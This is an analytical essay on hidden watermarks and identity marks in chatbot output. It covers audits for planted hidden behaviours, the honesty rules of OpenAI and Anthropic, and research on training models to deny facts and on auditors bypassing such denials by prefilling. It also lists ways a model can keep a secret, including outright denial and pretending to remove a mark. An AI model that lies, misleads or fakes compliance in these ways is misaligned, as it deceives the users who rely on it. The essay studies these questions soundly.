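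The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the test model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that looked inside the test model helped with some models, but none matched the best tools that did not, partly because the investigator misread the results. The success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools on the hardest group of models.

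Another approach is to make the model report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introspection Adapters* by training a small add-on that attaches to the model's weights. With the add-on, the investigator succeeded on 59% of attempts at the AuditBench models. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best outside tool, so the add-on's advantage may be very small. On a different model with 52 related quirks, the add-on revealed 16 of them but never the aim behind them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried the same method on eight other models, one of which had no hidden behaviour, and the rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%.

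Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal calculations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that made it, among other things, put chocolate in every recipe. Without the training data, an auditor using the tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools, so most attempts still failed. The tool's sentences can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them in other ways.

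These figures do not measure the chance of catching a real secret requirement. The investigators knew that nearly all the models had a hidden behaviour, which a real auditor would not know, and ten guesses is a generous allowance if a guess may lead to an accusation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results from planted behaviours can depend heavily on how researchers planted them, and may not apply to behaviours that arise naturally. Still, in these experiments skilled auditors with good tools often found broad behaviours, while auditors who could only ask questions almost never found narrow ones.

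### What the proposed checks would reveal

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose several ways to protect models against secret changes. One is to record a hash of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Each check covers only part of the problem:

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data records | Suspicious examples, where they came from and who added them | Harmful examples that look innocent, and anything outside training |
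| Weight hashes | Whether the company is running the model that auditors approved | Anything already in the approved model |
| Independent tests from outside | Behaviour that testers suspect and can trigger | Rare behaviour with an unknown trigger |
| Inspection of the weights | Signs of trained behaviour that has not appeared in any answer | System prompts, filters, other software and signs that the tools misread |

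Lamerton and Roger's results support keeping training records. They had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data. In a set where one conversation in eight was part of the plot, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were part of the plot. In a set where the share was about one in 32, three got the highest rating, and one of those was part of the plot. They argue that finding even one is enough to start an investigation. But if only one conversation in a million were suspicious, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, so auditors would have to search the whole set.

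Banerjee and Aarne were mainly concerned with spies, rogue employees and others who tamper with a model against the company's wishes. Under a government mandate, the company itself would add the behaviour and keep the records. A hash would then confirm that users were getting the approved model, including the required behaviour. But the company would have less reason to disguise the behaviour from its own engineers. An auditor who could read the training instructions, system prompts and filter settings might quickly find behaviour that months of questioning the model had missed.

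This makes the auditor's independence as important as the technical tools. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at the company's offices to investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms could easily miss a behaviour that the company wanted to hide.

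A company might also show auditors a different system from the one its users get. Goyal and colleagues trained AI systems to detect when a developer had passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive, although the experiment used small, simple models. To check a chatbot, auditors could ask a fixed set of questions inside the company while volunteers asked the same questions from ordinary accounts. Answers vary by chance, so each question would have to be asked many times, but a consistent difference would show that the public was not getting the system the auditors had examined.

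The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to give this work to its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, or to a new body outside the president's control. Either would be better placed to look for loyalty to the executive branch, but less help against a requirement that Congress itself had written into law. A gag rule in any country could also stop an auditor from telling the public about a required behaviour it had found. A law that created an audit would therefore have to specify whether the auditor could publish such a finding and, if not, which judge or legislator would receive it.

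## What a model should say when asked

Customers who suspected that their printers marked pages had to decode the dots themselves or ask Xerox. Chatbot users can ask the chatbot, which will probably give a fluent answer, but it may be false. A model's reports about itself come mostly from its training and its system prompt, both of which the company controls. For example, a model can't detect a text watermark as it writes, because the watermark affects how the software picks words after the model has calculated their probabilities.

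### Five ways to keep a secret

Suppose a translation service hides the customer's account number in every text, and the model's instructions mention this. The model could keep the secret in five ways:

1. Not volunteering it. The model translates a letter and doesn't bring up the number.
2. Declining to discuss it. When the customer asks about hidden marks, the model replies that it can't talk about them.
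3. Misleading the customer. The model replies, "I never put your name in a translation," which is true.
4. Denying it. The model replies that the text contains no hidden mark.
5. Pretending to try. The customer asks the model to remove any mark, and it changes a few words that it expects to make no difference.

Philosophers traditionally define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to get someone else to believe it. Only the denial clearly fits this definition. Deception is broader and covers any deliberate attempt to cause a false belief, even without a false statement. Kant gave the example of a man who packs his luggage so that people will think he is leaving on a journey. The pretended removal deceives in the same way.

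The remark about the customer's name is also deceptive, because a customer who has never heard of hidden account numbers will not think to ask about them. People sometimes defend such a remark by saying that a careful listener could spot the gap and ask about numbers too, which may be fair between two lawyers. Jennifer Saul argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading people is usually no better than lying to them. Here the customer ends up with the same false belief that a lie would have produced.

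Declining to answer differs from denying that the feature exists, because the customer learns that there may be something to find out. In the terms Pozen took from Scheppele, a refusal can leave the secret shallow, meaning that people know something is being kept from them, while a denial helps to keep it deep, meaning that they don't suspect it.

It is harder to judge a model that doesn't mention a mark. A model can't mention everything, and it hardly deceives anyone by leaving out a harmless presence mark. But if a dissident asks it to translate a leaflet for anonymous publication, the dissident needs above all to know that the translation carries a hidden account number.

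These definitions assume a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether AI models have either. For practical purposes, we can say that a model knows a fact if it can use that fact in other answers. The people who wrote the model's instructions have intentions, even if the model has none.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. By default, the October 2025 version forbids both lying and withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, but explicit instructions can override this default. In one example, a business tells the model to hide that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer is that the model isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". OpenAI adds that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies.

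For confidential information, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the secret. Its example is a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model should refuse to answer. If the user keeps probing and demands a yes or no on whether the model has recently seen part of the instruction, OpenAI approves the answer "NO", which it labels a lie.

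OpenAI allows its model to lie to protect some confidential instructions, because a persistent user could otherwise guess an instruction word by word and treat each refusal as confirmation. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare, and some secrets deserve this protection, such as a safety policy that itself contains dangerous information. The model may not lie to protect an instruction it only assumes is confidential. But the permission depends mainly on how OpenAI labels the secret, not on whether users have a right to know it, so a government that wanted an identity mark kept secret would surely ask for that label.

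Anthropic sets a stricter rule in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on Claude's intended character. Claude may decline to reveal its instructions but should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including through white lies or technically true statements meant to mislead. Claude also shouldn't pursue hidden agendas. If it holds back on a task, it should say so, though it need not give its reasons. Anthropic doesn't make honesty an absolute limit but describes it as close to one. Of the five acts, this rule allows Claude only silence and open refusal.

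The rule against hidden agendas in OpenAI's Model Spec has a loophole. The model must not covertly pursue goals without "disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level", which may be the user, the business or OpenAI itself. Under a literal reading, OpenAI's own consent could be enough. Other parts of the Spec narrow the loophole, including bans on steering users to earn revenue and on acting as an enforcer of the law. But the second ban applies only to the model, and OpenAI itself scans conversations automatically and, after human review, may report an imminent threat of serious harm to the police. A model that answered "I won't report you" without mentioning this would mislead the user.

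Few ChatGPT users have read the Spec, in which OpenAI publishes the conditions under which its models may lie, and those who have still can't tell which denials to doubt. This weakens the argument that publishing the conditions keeps the lies from being deceptive. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, false statements are acceptable when everyone has agreed to them, as in the board game Diplomacy, whose players know that they are playing.

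Written rules are also weak evidence of what a model will do. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between companies' published rules and their models' behaviour. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, although OpenAI's rules already discouraged this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do.

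### The promise about local laws

In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, including "due to local laws", and especially when the change could affect fundamental human rights. The promise covers OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. OpenAI also promises that adapting a product to a country will not override the Spec's main principles, except for legal compliance. A law could therefore make ChatGPT less candid on some subjects without OpenAI breaking these promises, as long as it told people about the change.

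A more detailed rule applies to individual answers. If a law makes the model leave something out, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why. If a law makes it add something, the answer must identify the addition. A Chinese chatbot that followed this rule could still refuse to discuss a banned topic, but it couldn't change the subject without explanation.

It is unclear whether the rule counts a watermark as added information. OpenAI probably had visible content in mind, but taken literally, the rule would require a notice on every answer OpenAI watermarks in the EU to comply with the AI Act. It is also unclear what the model should do when a law forbids the notice itself, since the model is supposed to both obey the law and tell the user. Refusing the request would be the most honest option, and the same rule allows refusal in some circumstances.

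The promise seems to have survived at least one revision. A copy on the Chinese programming site CSDN, apparently of the December 2025 version, repeats it word for word. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes of 18 August 2026, including a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and don't mention the promise. But they also refer to "a few other small changes", so the promise could have been removed without being listed.

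In March 2026 OpenAI said that it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It also explained that its Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. Watermarking, filtering and logging can all happen outside the model, so the promise may not cover them.

### "Does anything in this text identify me?"

Suppose a user wants to publish a leaflet anonymously and asks this about a draft that the model wrote. The honest answer depends on what mark the text carries and what the model knows about it:

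| Situation | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| Disclosed presence mark | "It has a hidden pattern showing that I probably helped to write it. According to the company, the pattern contains nothing about you." |
| Disclosed identity mark | "Yes. It contains a hidden number that the company can link to your account." |
| Secret identity mark that the model doesn't know about | "I don't know of any hidden identifier, but I can't inspect the software that handles my answers, so I can't rule one out." |
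| Secret identity mark under a gag rule | "I can't discuss hidden marks." |

With a presence mark, a plain "no" would be true of the mark but could still mislead the user. The company may have stored the conversation under the user's account, and the leaflet may mention a street or event that few people know about. The user asked about the whole text, so a good answer would cover these risks.

If the model doesn't know about the secret mark, a plain "no" would be false but not a lie. It would still be careless, because the model has no basis for being so sure. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes people who speak without caring whether what they say is true, and a company that trains its model to reassure users regardless of the facts is doing something similar. A model with no secret mark would also have to give the more cautious answer in the table, so users can't rely on that answer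 to work out which service is safe.

The gag rule is the hardest case, because a refusal can reveal the secret. Suppose one of 100 services has a secret identity mark. If only that service's model refuses to discuss marks, its refusal proves that the mark exists. If half of the other 99 refuse as well, a refusal raises the probability only from 1% to about 2%. If they all refuse, a refusal reveals nothing. The British policy of neither confirming nor denying that a notice exists follows the same logic. But if every model refuses, the 99 services without a mark can't tell their users that they have none.

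Under OpenAI's ranking, the model could deny that the hidden mark exists, but only if OpenAI had explicitly labelled the mark confidential. Anthropic's rules would not allow this. A law that bans a company from revealing an order doesn't necessarily require the company to lie about it, so a company that chose denial couldn't automatically say the law had forced it to.

The model can also advise anyone who would be in danger if identified to write the leaflet themselves rather than rely on a chatbot's assurance. This advice is sound in all four situations. Giving it to everyone who asks reveals no secret, and it may help the user more than a yes or no.

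### When the model does not know

A company could avoid the conflict between honesty and secrecy by never telling the model about the mark. The model could then sincerely deny that the mark exists, and the company could claim that its model never lies.

The claim would be true, but it would not excuse the company. If a minister hides a scandal from his press officer and then sends her out to deny it, she isn't lying, but he is deceiving the journalists, and her sincerity makes the deception more effective. A company does the same if it knows about a mark, withholds that information from its model and lets the model answer "no".

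The model's ignorance is a better defence in two cases. If the company doesn't know about the identifier either, a false answer is an honest mistake. Camera makers were in this position before researchers discovered sensor fingerprints. And if the model admits that it can't rule out a hidden mark, its answer isn't deceptive, though the company may still be wrong to keep the mark secret.

If honesty rules apply only to the model, a company can benefit from keeping it ignorant. Under Anthropic's constitution, it is dishonest for Claude to give a watered-down answer while presenting it as a full effort. Five months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic released Fable 5 with silent limits that had much the same effect on users. Anthropic imposed those limits from outside the model, so Claude may not have known of anything to disclose. A better rule would also bar the company from letting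 its model make claims about the product that the company knows are false.

### Training a model to deny one fact

If the model does know about the mark, the company could train it to deny this. Such training can work, at least against direct questions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to write as if it knew that the user was a woman, but to deny knowing this when asked. Auditors could often get around the denials, for example by writing the first few words of the model's answer.

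A model that learns to lie about one thing may also become less honest about others. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can learn the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. About 20% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were then harmful or hostile, and it became more likely to answer simple factual questions falsely.

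This broader misbehaviour did not appear when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content. Training a model to lie to someone who trusts it may therefore be riskier than training it to say openly that it won't answer because the information is confidential. This is only an inference, since writing flawed code isn't the same as denying a fact, and a single denial might be too small a part of training to have much effect.

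Training a model to be honest about one thing can also make it more honest about others. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan trained a model to admit its factual mistakes, and it became much more willing to admit to hidden objectives they had given it. This makes it more plausible that training a model to deny one thing could lead it to deny others, though they did not test this.

Before release, a company could test whether training a model to deny the mark also makes it give other false answers about itself. It could train one copy to deny the mark and another to decline to discuss it, then ask each copy 1,000 questions about itself that are unrelated to the mark and to which the company knows the answers. If the first copy gave 30 false answers and the second gave 10, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A government should want to see the results before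 it requires a denial, because its own officials may rely on the same model.

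## What is known about the effect on trust

A company that hides a required feature, or a government that asks it to, is guessing how users will react if they find out. There is little evidence on this, and people often misread it because they confuse three effects on trust: the effect of the feature itself, the effect of being told about it in advance, and the effect of learning that someone hid it.

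Suppose a translation service asks four similar groups of customers how much they trust it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

| Group | Trust |
|---|---|
| Their translations carry no hidden mark | 80 |
| Their translations carry a mark, but they never hear of it | 80 |
| The company told them about the mark when they signed up | 74 |
| They learned about the mark from a newspaper a year later | 60 |

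The mark alone does no damage here, since customers who don't know about it are as satisfied as those without it. Telling customers about it lowers trust by 6 points, because some of them dislike being marked. If a newspaper reveals it instead, trust falls by 20 points, of which 14 are due to the concealment. A newspaper that compared trust before and after its own story would mistakenly attribute the whole fall to secrecy.

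Real studies rarely have more than two of these groups. Google's test on Gemini comes closest to comparing the first two. Ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers hardly differed, but they measured satisfaction with single answers rather than trust in Google.

### Features that people knew about

In January 1999 Intel announced that its new Pentium III chip would carry a unique serial number that websites could read. The company hoped this would make online shopping safer and help businesses keep track of their computers. Owners could turn the number off, but it came back on whenever they restarted the machine.

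Privacy groups launched a boycott of Intel on 25 January, with a parody of its logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Intel gave way four hours later, according to Associated Press' *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999). It promised free software to keep the chip's serial number off, and said the number would be off by default in chips it had not yet made. Four of the groups still argued, in a letter to Intel's chief executive published with ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), that people might have to identify themselves online whatever the default was. IT World Canada reported that browsers and other software could secretly turn the number back on.

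Intel left the processor serial number out of its next chip. An anonymous source at the company told McCullagh (*Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID*, 2000) that the benefits did not outweigh the "bad rep". According to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), Intel officially denied that privacy groups had caused the decision, though a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity". Microsoft told the same reporter that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. Bad publicity probably led Intel to drop the feature, which few people wanted anyway.

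Intel had announced the number before the chips went on sale, so the episode shows how a few organised critics reacted to the feature itself, not to its concealment. It doesn't show what ordinary buyers thought, and none of these reports gives sales figures.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI had surveyed said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* gives the likely reason in its headline. In another survey OpenAI had commissioned, people around the world favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. The two results are compatible because many people want to check others' writing without having their own checked.

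The 30% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It measured what people expected to do, on the assumption that they could switch to an unmarked rival. European law has since removed much of that choice within the EU.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that Business Insider interviewed four of them. Anthropic said it had seen no overall rise in cancellations. It said this within days of the announcement and gave no figures, but dozens of posts are few for a company that had 300,000 business customers a year earlier. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* pointed out that some of the posts also cited a newspaper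 article about the business dealings of the chief executive's wife as a reason for leaving.

The only poll among these reports is weak evidence. Lawson (2026), in *Claude AI Watermark*, asked readers of an AI newsletter whether the watermark made them less likely to use Claude, and 57% of the 187 who answered said yes. The respondents were self-selected, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points. The question was also about intentions, and people who say they will leave a service often stay.

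The users who complained feared what clients, employers and universities would think, and few seem to have feared that Anthropic would identify them. One of the four, who works in public policy, had paid at least $100 a month for Claude. He worried that the watermark would remain in his own writing after Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations. His account appears in *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raised the same concern about press releases that people write and Claude tidies up.

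He was right to worry about translation but probably not about spelling. Suppose a simple watermark makes 65% of the words Claude chooses match the key, against 50% by chance. If Claude changed 20 words in a 400-word press release, about 203 words would match instead of 200. No detector could notice that difference, because the number of matches typically varies by 10 by chance. If Claude translated all 400 words, about 260 would match, and the extra 60 would be six times the typical variation. Anthropic explains this too, but a worried customer could easily remember only its warning that proofread text can carry a mark.

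It isn't clear whether Anthropic disclosed the watermark before using it. 凤凰网 reported that the watermark had been in use since 2 August, more than a week before the protests, while Anthropic wrote on 14 August that "future" models would have it. Some customers may therefore have believed that the company had already watermarked their work.

### What people did after the Snowden disclosures

The best data on how people react to discovering hidden surveillance come from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the NSA. Early stories described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from large internet companies. The public had no warning, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the stories appeared.

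Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them.

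A simple average can't distinguish a sudden drop from a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted a line with a break in it:

views = a + b × month + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here b is the trend before June 2013, c is the sudden change in views and d is the change in the trend. He left out the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza had twice sent huge numbers of readers to it. For the other 47 articles, c was a drop of about 694,000 views, or 24%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000.

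These figures probably overstate the effect. Traffic to all of English Wikipedia fell by about 15% in the same month, which leaves about nine percentage points of the drop to explain. The claim that the effect lasted depends on excluding the Hamas article. When Penney included it, he found no significant change in the trend. Excluding it was reasonable, but a result that depends on one article out of 48 is fragile.

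Penney's comparison groups help, but less than they first appear to. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26%, while views of articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by only 2%. But in one version of the analysis, views of articles about security agencies fell by 19%, which is fairly close to 26%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The gap widened after Penney corrected for the way each month's traffic resembles the last, with drops of 7% for the security agency articles and 25% for the most sensitive ones.

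Another possible explanation is that readers were unusually curious about terrorism in the spring, after two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon that April, and then lost interest. A comparison with articles about bridges could not detect such a change.

Other evidence makes some effect believable. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries, and Penney cites its finding that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change in the US as small but definite, and called headlines saying that Americans no longer searched for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration". In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, described in an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016), 87% of American adults had heard of the Snowden stories. About a third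 of those said they had changed their internet or phone habits, for example by avoiding certain words online.

People did much less to protect themselves. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed Americans' web use for 30 weeks after the first reports. The number of people using the anonymous browsing tool Tor rose by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but had fallen back by the second week. Bing searches rose far more for the birth of Prince George than for topics related to PRISM.

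This doesn't contradict Penney, because avoiding an article on dirty bombs takes no effort and installing Tor does. Preibusch also mentions that Facebook reported lower trust among its users but no drop in how often they used the site, so continued use is poor evidence that people still trust a product.

None of these studies isolates the effect of secrecy. Someone who avoids an article because the NSA may be watching would presumably have avoided it just as carefully if the NSA had announced the programme. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, has a better design but leaves the same gap. It reports causal evidence from a field experiment that collecting people's digital traces discourages lawful communication, but it doesn't show how much worse people react when the collection is hidden.

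### When people admit to using AI

Experiments suggest that disclosing the use of AI at work can reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, designers and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who didn't mention it. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and changing the wording did not prevent it. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) similarly reports four experiments in which 4,439 participants rated people who used AI as less competent and less motivated.

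Schilke and Reimann's last experiment bears most directly on hidden features. Trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it. So whether silence pays depends on the risk of exposure. If admitting costs D points of trust and exposure costs E, silence has the smaller expected cost only when

chance of exposure < D / E

If D were 10 and E were 15, for example, keeping quiet would be the better choice as long as the chance of exposure was below two in three. A watermark raises that chance, so the Claude users who worried about their clients understood their position quite well.

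These results concern trust in authors, so we should be careful about applying them to tools. When a designer admits to using AI, the client learns that the designer may have put in less work or skill than the client assumed. When a company discloses a watermark, its customers may dislike the mark, but they have no obvious reason to think the company lazy or incompetent. The finding that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does seems more likely to apply to companies, since they too can look as though they had something to hide, but this is a guess until someone tests it on a product.

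### Why people kept buying colour printers

People kept buying colour printers after the tracing dots became widely known, which seems to contradict the idea that discovery destroys trust. There are at least four possible explanations.

Many buyers probably never heard about the dots, which were reported as news again in 2017 when the FBI arrested Reality Winner. If that is the main reason people kept buying the printers, the sales are not evidence of how people react when they find out about the dots.

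Informed buyers may also have had no alternative to switch to. EFF saw no dots on Oki and Samsung printers, which weakens this explanation, because those brands should have gained customers after 2005 if many people had cared. Sales figures by brand could test this, but no published study seems to have tried. Even if the figures showed no gain, cautious buyers might have cared but not switched, for fear of marks that nobody had found yet.

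People probably keep buying printers that add tracking dots in large part because they feel little harm from them. The dots don't make a letter look worse, and hardly anyone has a reason to print something the police would want to trace. It is hard to distinguish this from indifference to privacy, because people who have suffered no harm and people who don't care about privacy buy the same printers. Researchers could distinguish the two by surveying owners about how they would feel if the dots had exposed a whistleblower.

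The sales figures show that an industry can survive a hidden identity mark, but not that buyers accepted the mark. Similarly, Facebook's steady traffic didn't show that its users still trusted it.

### The missing comparison

To measure how much hiding a feature reduces trust, researchers would have to give the same feature to two similar groups, telling one about it at the start and letting the other find out later. None of the studies above does this for a product.

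In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced its watermark but hid the marker in Claude Code. The two features differed too much for this to serve as a natural version of the experiment. The watermark affected everyone's text, while the marker affected a small number of connections and came during a dispute with Chinese companies. The reactions to the marker are also mostly opinions. *Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns* (Tarre, 2026) quotes one security specialist who found the marker unsurprising but worried about the precedent.

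A large company could run a proper experiment without much difficulty. It could add a harmless presence mark to a new product, tell a random half of its customers when they signed up, and tell the rest three months later that the mark had been there all along. It would then compare how many in each group cancelled and how much they believed the company's other statements about privacy. If 5% of the first group and 7% of the second cancelled, about 2,200 customers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

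To run this experiment, the company would have to deceive half of its customers for three months, which is a good reason to use volunteers who have agreed to join a study without knowing every detail in advance. Volunteers who expect a surprise may mind it less than ordinary customers would, so even this experiment would probably underestimate the damage to trust.

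## What laws require users to be told

When a law specifies what a company must disclose, the company no longer needs to guess how customers will react. These laws differ in who gets the information, what it covers and when it arrives, and some of the information can be read only by machines. AI transparency laws mostly protect people who come across a model's output rather than the person using the model.

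### A notice in the car manual

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder, which stores up to about 30 seconds of data when the car crashes. A US regulation, 49 CFR 563.11, requires manufacturers to print a fixed statement about it in the owner's manual. FindLaw's *Information in owner's manual* reproduces the wording. Manufacturers must tell owners that the car has a recorder, what it is for, and some of the data it stores, such as the car's speed and whether the seat belts were fastened. They must also say that the recorder stores nothing in normal driving and never stores a name or the place of a crash.

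The statement then adds that police can read the data if they have special equipment and access to the car, and that they could combine it with personal details from a crash investigation. A manufacturer might have preferred to leave out these facts. Without them, "no personal data" would be true but misleading, since an owner might conclude that nobody could connect the recording to the driver.

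The rule requires the notice but not the recorder. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes the recorders the rule covers as "voluntarily installed", and Federal Register's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) gives public awareness as the reason for the notice. Governments wanted printer dots, but nobody required a notice about them. A notice for a Xerox DocuColor would have needed only three sentences: "This printer adds tiny yellow dots to its pages. They contain its serial number and the date and time of printing. Police may be able to use them to trace the printer's buyer."

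A manual is an imperfect place for such a notice. Buyers usually get the manual after they have paid, few people read it all, and someone who borrows the car may never see it. A notice also doesn't limit what others may do with the data. Congress addressed that separately in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which says the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee and generally requires others to get consent or a court order to retrieve it. The EU made recorders compulsory in new cars but banned them from storing anything that could identify the individual vehicle or its owner, which shows that a law can require a recording feature and also prevent it from being used for identification.

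### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four separate duties, which European Commission's *Article 50* sets out in their current form:

- Companies that make chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that make generative AI must mark its output so that a machine can detect it.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to categorise people by their biometric data must inform the people exposed to it.
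- Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. That may be why OpenAI could wait until the autumn to watermark ChatGPT's text. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

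The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the chatbot duty strictly. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions or the documentation does not count, so the American car notice would not qualify. A watermark doesn't count either, because users can't perceive it. Companies must also design a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature, but no equivalent rule requires a chatbot to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is marking the text.

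The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for translations.

### Whether users must learn about the mark

The marking duty is meant for people other than the user, since someone who asks a chatbot for text already knows where it came from. According to the European Commission, the duty should help anyone who may come across AI-generated content to recognise it, and help groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

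The voluntary Code of Practice exempts plain text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because its drafters considered watermarks too unreliable below that length. They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve, but Nemecek and colleagues found that even 200 tokens is often too few for reliable watermarking. The Code also exempts source code of any length. The Act itself exempts systems that a law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, so an undercover police chatbot may write unmarked messages.

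Neither Article 50 nor the European Commission's Code requires a company to tell its users how the mark works. The Code only "encourages" companies to publish explanations for business customers and simpler material for the public. Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people clearly, at the latest when they are first exposed to the content, but for marks, the Code treats this as a duty to give clear results to anyone who uses the detector. Readers therefore learn about a text's origin only if they suspect something and check, and most cannot use the detectors for plain text.

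Other parts of the Code make it hard to keep a mark's existence secret. Signatories must provide a free detector, publish how to access it, and forbid customers to remove metadata marks. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their detectors work together. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use. A careful customer could work out from this that a mark exists, but not necessarily what it contains.

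The Code does not directly ban secret identity marks, but using one would probably break it. Signatories should leave privacy-sensitive information out of metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, though this advice does not cover watermarks. If a watermark contains additional information, however, the detector has to include it in its results. Read literally, this rule would require a company that hid an account number in a text to show it to anyone who checked the text. Showing the number could make the harm to privacy worse, and data-protection law would probably forbid it.

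The Code gives users clearer rights over logging than over watermarking, although only watermarking is mandatory. A company that logs its model's output, keeping copies so that it can recognise the output later, must let users see its logging policy and control what the company stores and for how long.

### Identifiers in China, India and California

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a label that people can see, such as a line at the start or end of a text saying that AI generated it. They also require a machine-readable label in the file's metadata, which must contain the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

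Plain text from a chatbot has no metadata, so under Chinese law the reader should see a label, while under EU law the text usually has only a watermark that the reader can't see.

The Chinese reference number identifies a piece of content, not a person. But Chinese rules also require AI companies to verify their users' real identities, so a company that stores the number with the user's account could trace a file to that user. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the company may provide one if it explains the user's duty to label the content and keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. That record may make people who request such a copy for privacy easier to trace.

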